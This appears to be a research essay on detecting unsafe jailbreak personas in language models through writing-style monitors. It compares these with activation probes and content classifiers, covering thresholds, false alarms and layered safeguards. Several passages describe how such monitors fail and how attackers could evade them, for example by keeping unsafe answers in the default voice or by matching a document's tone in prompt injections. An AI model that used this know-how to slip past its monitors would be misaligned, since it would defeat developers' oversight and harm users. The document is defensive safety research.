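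How researchers count successes can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models. One type of attack had a success rate of 96.0 per cent when they searched the answers for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent when a judge model assessed the content. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Rankings of models may be more stable than rankings of attacks, since Helm and colleagues' two judging methods gave rates that correlated at 0.86 across 79 models. Persona studies still have a particular reason to avoid phrase searches, because a model that refuses while playing a villain may use none of the usual phrases.

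Robust models also create a sampling problem. If an attack succeeds on 2 of 100 requests and each answer is 200 words long, the researcher has only 400 words of unsafe text, compared with 12,000 if it succeeds on 60. Short samples inflate Delta, so the robust model's persona would appear more distant even if both personas were equally distinct from their models' default voices. Cutting every sample to 400 words would remove this bias but add a lot of noise. The persona's answers to harmless requests could provide more text.

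Testing the within-model claim with a measure of style would be much easier. A researcher could repeat the two-turn test with a single model and calculate Delta between each role's first-turn answers and the default answers to the same questions. Each role's ten answers would together provide a few thousand words if they were long enough, all written before any harmful question. With 275 roles, a correlation of about 0.12 would be significant. The researcher could then check whether Delta predicts harm as well as the Assistant Axis does, and whether it still does so among roles of similar moral character, such as different kinds of demon.

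## Does a distinct style make unsafe behaviour easier to detect?

If an unsafe persona writes differently from the default voice, each of its answers provides some evidence of the change, even if the size of the difference doesn't indicate how vulnerable the model is. A monitor could use that evidence without access to the model's activations. How well the monitor worked would depend on how much the two styles differ, how much ordinary answers vary, and how rare unsafe answers are.

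### A style monitor, step by step

The developer first collects several thousand ordinary answers and stores a profile of the default voice, such as the average rate of each function word or the average style embedding. The monitor then scores each new answer by its distance from the profile. To set a threshold, the developer scores a second sample of harmless answers and chooses *τ* so that only a small share *α* of them score higher:

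*τ* = the (1 − *α*) quantile of the harmless scores

With 10,000 harmless answers and an *α* of 1 per cent, *τ* is the score that 100 of them exceed. The monitor flags any later answer that scores above *τ*, and a person or a slower classifier reviews it. Short answers have a large Delta by chance, so each range of lengths needs its own threshold.

A monitor that flags answers far from the default style needs no examples of unsafe text, so it could detect a new persona, but it would also flag harmless answers in an unusual style. A developer who has samples of an unsafe persona can instead score how much closer an answer is to that persona than to the default. This flags fewer harmless answers but may miss other personas.

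A style monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on the harmless answers used to set its threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, setting each threshold to flag 5 per cent of a curated set of harmless prompts. With these thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to another. A style monitor calibrated on curated test questions would probably have the same problem, since real users also ask for harmless answers in unusual styles, such as limericks or slang.

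Writers whose style varies are also harder to monitor. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a software change comes from the account's owner, and that gave weaker protection to accounts without a stable style. A chatbot's style is fairly stable when it explains things, but much less stable when it writes whatever users ask for.

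### A detector based on word frequencies

Luo and Gowda (2026) ran the closest published test of such a monitor in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*. They gave four small models (distilgpt2, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Gemma model) harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. Their detector used TF-IDF, which counts the words and phrases in an answer and gives more weight to those that few other answers contain. A logistic regression turned the weighted counts into a probability that the jailbreak had succeeded. Unlike the monitor described above, the detector was trained on labelled examples of both successful and failed jailbreaks.

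With three answers per request, the detector had an AUC of 0.702 on distilgpt2 and 0.670 on Gemma. The area under the precision–recall curve was much lower, at 0.180 and 0.051. This area is the average precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags). Guessing would score about the same as the share of unsafe cases, which was about 0.02 on Gemma. The detector did better than guessing there, but most of its flags would still have been wrong.

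These figures are very imprecise because there were only 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2 and 4 on Gemma. With four positive cases among roughly 200, Gemma's AUC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.15, so it is compatible with guessing.

The same problem affects tests of whether a detector trained on one model works on another. A detector trained on the smaller Qwen had an AUC of 0.95 on the larger Qwen but only 0.52 on Gemma, which suggests that it had learned features specific to the Qwen family. But a detector trained on distilgpt2, which is no more closely related to Gemma than Qwen is, had an AUC of 0.82 on Gemma. With so few positive cases, chance could explain much of the difference.

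The detector's most heavily weighted phrases for a successful jailbreak included "start by", "the following", "here are" and "you should". None of the top 50 referred explicitly to harm, and 32 per cent were typical of instructions. The phrases that counted towards a safe answer included "unfortunately", "therefore" and "conclusion". The detector therefore distinguished instructions from refusals and essays, a difference of register. It gave a high score to a refusal that went on to offer "some resources", and low scores to harmful answers written as stories or descriptions. Only 3 of the 16 successful jailbreaks on distilgpt2 contained a phrase typical of instructions.

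The labels may be partly responsible. Luo and Gowda used simple rules to decide whether a jailbreak had succeeded, and one rule checked for "harmful or instruction-like behaviour", so a detector trained on those labels could learn to recognise instructions. Also, distilgpt2 is an old text-completion model with no assistant character, so it has no default voice to depart from. The study is good evidence that a detector can mistake register for harm, but weak evidence of how well style would reveal a current model's unsafe persona.

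### Changes of author and word-rank curves

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will read. Since the hidden text usually has a different author, the detector looks for an abrupt change of style. It divides the document into overlapping windows of 50 tokens and measures nine features in each, including function words, sentence length and capital letters. It calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbouring windows, which also underlies Jensen–Shannon Delta, and flags the document if the largest value exceeds a threshold.

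On 80 synthetic documents, adding this detector to a set of pattern-matching rules raised the F1 score from 0.889 to 1. But Munirathinam had written those documents knowing what the detector measured, and the hidden instructions were in a conspicuously different style. A later test used 50 new documents, 30 of which contained instructions that matched the tone of the surrounding text. On its own, the detector caught none of these 30. It also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, both wiki pages that moved from a list to ordinary prose.

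Munirathinam tested the method only on text that a model reads. In principle, it could also find the point where a model's own answer changes voice, for example where a cautious introduction gives way to a villain's speech. False alarms could be common, though, because chatbots' answers often switch between lists and prose. The detector also ignores texts under 100 tokens.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, studied how quickly word frequency falls from the most common token to the rarest. If *r* is a token's rank, its frequency is approximately

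*f*(*r*) = *C* / (*r* + *q*)^*s*

where *C* sets the overall scale, *q* flattens the top of the curve and *s* controls how steeply the rest falls. They fitted this curve to text by six models on five kinds of subject matter, and the fit was close in nearly every case. When they combined the subjects, *q* ranged from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1. The uncertainty in each model's value was at most about 0.10, so a few thousand tokens could help identify a model.

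They propose fitting the curve to a rolling window of recent answers and investigating whenever it moves, which might reveal jailbreaks and other problems. They did not test this use and say it needs its own validation. Their error-detection experiments covered unsupported or false statements. On a benchmark of news summaries, their score detected errors with an AUC of 0.585.

The proposal has several weaknesses as a detector of unsafe personas. Subject matter changed the curve more than the choice of model did, so a morning of coding questions might look like a change of model. The curve also ignores which token has which rank. If a persona swapped the default voice's frequencies of "I" and "of", Delta would rise but the curve would stay the same. One unsafe answer would also hardly affect a window of 1,000.

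The method may work better for detecting a change in the whole model, such as one caused by a fine-tuning run that went wrong. Even then, the developer could measure the model's behaviour directly, as Kaplan did.

### Detection from inside the model

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, classified prompts by the activations they produce. They reduced each prompt's activations at a given layer to 20 numbers using tensor decomposition, which summarises a large block of numbers with a few recurring patterns. A simple classifier trained on these 20 numbers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models they tested.

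They then used the classifiers to protect an abliterated copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They skipped any layer whose classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 70 per cent. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts from producing a harmful answer, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still received a proper answer. Garbled answers to jailbreak prompts counted as successes, so the method may have stopped some attacks by disrupting the model's ability to write.

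Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were attempts to impose a persona on the model. A style monitor might be most useful in these cases, because a persona is likely to change how the answer sounds. A developer with access to activations could also try monitoring the toxic persona feature, which responds to this kind of prompt.

Nobody seems to have compared internal detection with a style monitor on the same conversations. One practical advantage of a style monitor is that it needs only the text. A business that uses a model through another company's service could therefore run one, but it usually couldn't inspect the model's activations.

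Internal detectors also perform much worse under realistic conditions than their AUCs suggest. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 1 per cent false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average across twelve kinds of attack, although average AUCs reached 0.962. One detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a particular kind of attack but caught only 0.2 per cent of those attacks when its threshold was set for 5 per cent false alarms. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but not higher than the top few per cent, where a monitor's threshold has to be set. With Llama 2, letting false alarms rise from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent increased detection of the same kind of attack from 11 to 100 per cent.

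### One unsafe answer in a thousand

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 answers is unsafe, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are unsafe and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless answers. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are unsafe, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

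*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but not if it blocks the answer or reports the user. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent with no loss of detection.

Catching 90 per cent of unsafe answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is already very demanding. If the scores of safe and unsafe answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, it takes an AUC of about 0.995. The invented persona from the earlier discussion of text length would fall far short of that:

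| Words per answer | AUC | Unsafe answers caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.62 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 800 | 0.73 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 3,200 | 0.89 | 28% | 2.7% |

The figures in the table are based on a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 1 unsafe answer in 1,000. With 200-word answers, more than 99 per cent of flags would be wrong.

Long conversations provide more text, but also more chances for false alarms. If each answer had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation with 50 answers would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Scoring the conversation as a whole may work better. Scoring sixteen 200-word answers together would raise the AUC from 0.62 to about 0.89 if the persona stayed constant.

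Activation monitors can already handle very long conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports one that flagged few of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. On isolated requests, classifiers built from language models did better than activation monitoring at low false-alarm rates. A style monitor would have even more trouble with isolated requests, because it would have only one answer to measure.

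### Harmless role-play and harm in the default voice

False alarms would affect some users more than others, and people who write fiction with a chatbot would get many of them. In *The Assistant Axis*, models drifted from their default character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed close to it in conversations about coding. If their writing style drifts as well, a monitor might flag someone talking about grief and miss someone getting help with malware. Models also echo their users to some extent, so people who write in slang or dialect might get more false alarms.

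The opposite error occurs when the model gives a harmful answer in its default voice. If a share *s* of unsafe answers come from a distinctive persona and the rest sound like ordinary answers, the overall detection rate is

*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*

where *d* is now the detection rate for the distinctive persona. If *s* is 0.3, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.01, the monitor catches about 29 per cent of unsafe answers. A perfect measure of style would raise this only to about 31 per cent, because the other 70 per cent of unsafe answers have no unusual style to detect.

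Nobody has published an estimate of *s* for real misuse. Its value would depend on which attacks people use. Models that simply comply, and models without refusals, probably keep most of the default voice. If they produce most harmful answers, improving the style measure will achieve very little.

### Changing the style on purpose

Someone who knows about a style monitor can try to keep the unsafe answers close to the default voice. The discontinuity detector caught all 20 prompt injections in one set, but none after Munirathinam rewrote them to avoid it. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* did not test people who deliberately imitated an account owner's style, so its results may not hold against them.

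Some evidence suggests that imitating a style well enough to fool a detector is difficult. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompting a model to write like a particular person did not fool authorship verification methods. But that task requires the model to reproduce somebody else's habits, whereas a jailbroken model only has to write as it usually does to avoid a style monitor.

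An attack that depends on a persona may be harder to disguise. If the persona's voice helps keep the model in character, an instruction to sound like the Assistant might also bring back some of the Assistant's caution. Avoiding the monitor would then lower the attack's success rate. This is plausible given the effects of steering along the Assistant Axis, but untested for writing style.

Content classifiers, which judge what an answer says, have an advantage over detectors that rely on style. An attacker who wants usable instructions can accept them in any voice, as long as the answer contains them in some form.

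### What style could add to a content classifier

Even a weak style score could be useful if it caught unsafe answers that a content classifier missed. Anthropic's work on jailbreak defences offers a parallel. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe, a detector that uses the protected model's activations and takes very little compute. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons, the combination let through fewer successful attacks than either detector alone. It also did better than a combination of two text classifiers, apparently because the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's. They chose the best weighting using the same exchanges on which they reported the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

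In the production version, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to the classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of a month's traffic. A style score also takes little compute, but it would probably be a bad choice for the first stage. In the invented example with 200-word answers, a threshold that sent 5.5 per cent of harmless answers to the classifier would send only about 12 per cent of the unsafe ones, and the classifier would not be run on the rest. It would be safer to run the content classifier on everything and add the style score to its result.

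Whether this helps depends on how much the two detectors' mistakes overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that check the same input. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose a content classifier misses 10 per cent of unsafe answers and a style monitor misses 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 7 per cent of unsafe answers get past both, so the style monitor is worth having even though it performs poorly alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, 8.4 per cent get past both. At a correlation of about 0.22, the figure reaches 10 per cent and the style monitor adds nothing.

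The correlation could be positive or negative. A harmful answer in calm, ordinary prose may be hard for both detectors to catch. But a persona that hints at its subject in strange language might get past a content classifier even though its style is very unusual.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are discouraging for combining safeguards in general. They tested seven safeguards, and the one that looked for unusual patterns on the surface of a prompt blocked no attacks at its chosen threshold. No pair of safeguards had failures that clearly overlapped more than those in two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, and much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Combining safeguards also increased false alarms. Together, the seven refused 83 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60 per cent implied by their separate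 rates.

### A test of the added value

Researchers could test whether style helps by comparing a content classifier alone with the same classifier plus a style score. The unsafe answers should come from all four kinds of unsafe persona, with some attacks reserved for the final test. The harmless answers should come from real use and include plenty of fiction, role-play, emotional conversations and ordinary instructions. The researchers would choose the style score's weight on separate data, then set both systems to the same false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Otherwise the combined system might catch more unsafe answers simply because it flags more answers overall. At that rate, 100,000 harmless answers would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well.

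The main result would be the number of unsafe answers that each system catches and the other misses. Suppose the combined system catches 30 of 1,000 unsafe answers that the classifier misses, and misses 12 that the classifier catches. The net gain is 1.8 percentage points, with a *p*-value of about 0.008 on an exact paired test. The researchers should also report the gain for each kind of persona, because a large improvement on theatrical villains could hide a lack of improvement on plain compliance.

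A third system should combine the classifier with only length and formatting. Ding and colleagues checked for persona drift without a judge model, using a simple set of six features that included line breaks, em-dashes and response length. If such features help as much as the full style score, there is little reason to measure function words.

The style score also needs controls. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, is a good example. It tested whether 157 function words could distinguish papers written before and after language models became common, and compared the result with three controls: a classifier that used 300 content words, an arbitrary split of earlier papers, and randomly shuffled labels. For a style monitor, the content-word classifier would show how well topic alone distinguishes the unsafe persona from the default voice,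 and two batches of default answers could replace the arbitrary split.

The researchers should then repeat the test with attackers who know about the style score and try to evade it. If the score no longer improves detection, it might still help against people who reuse published attacks, but a developer couldn't rely on it against anyone who had studied the monitor.
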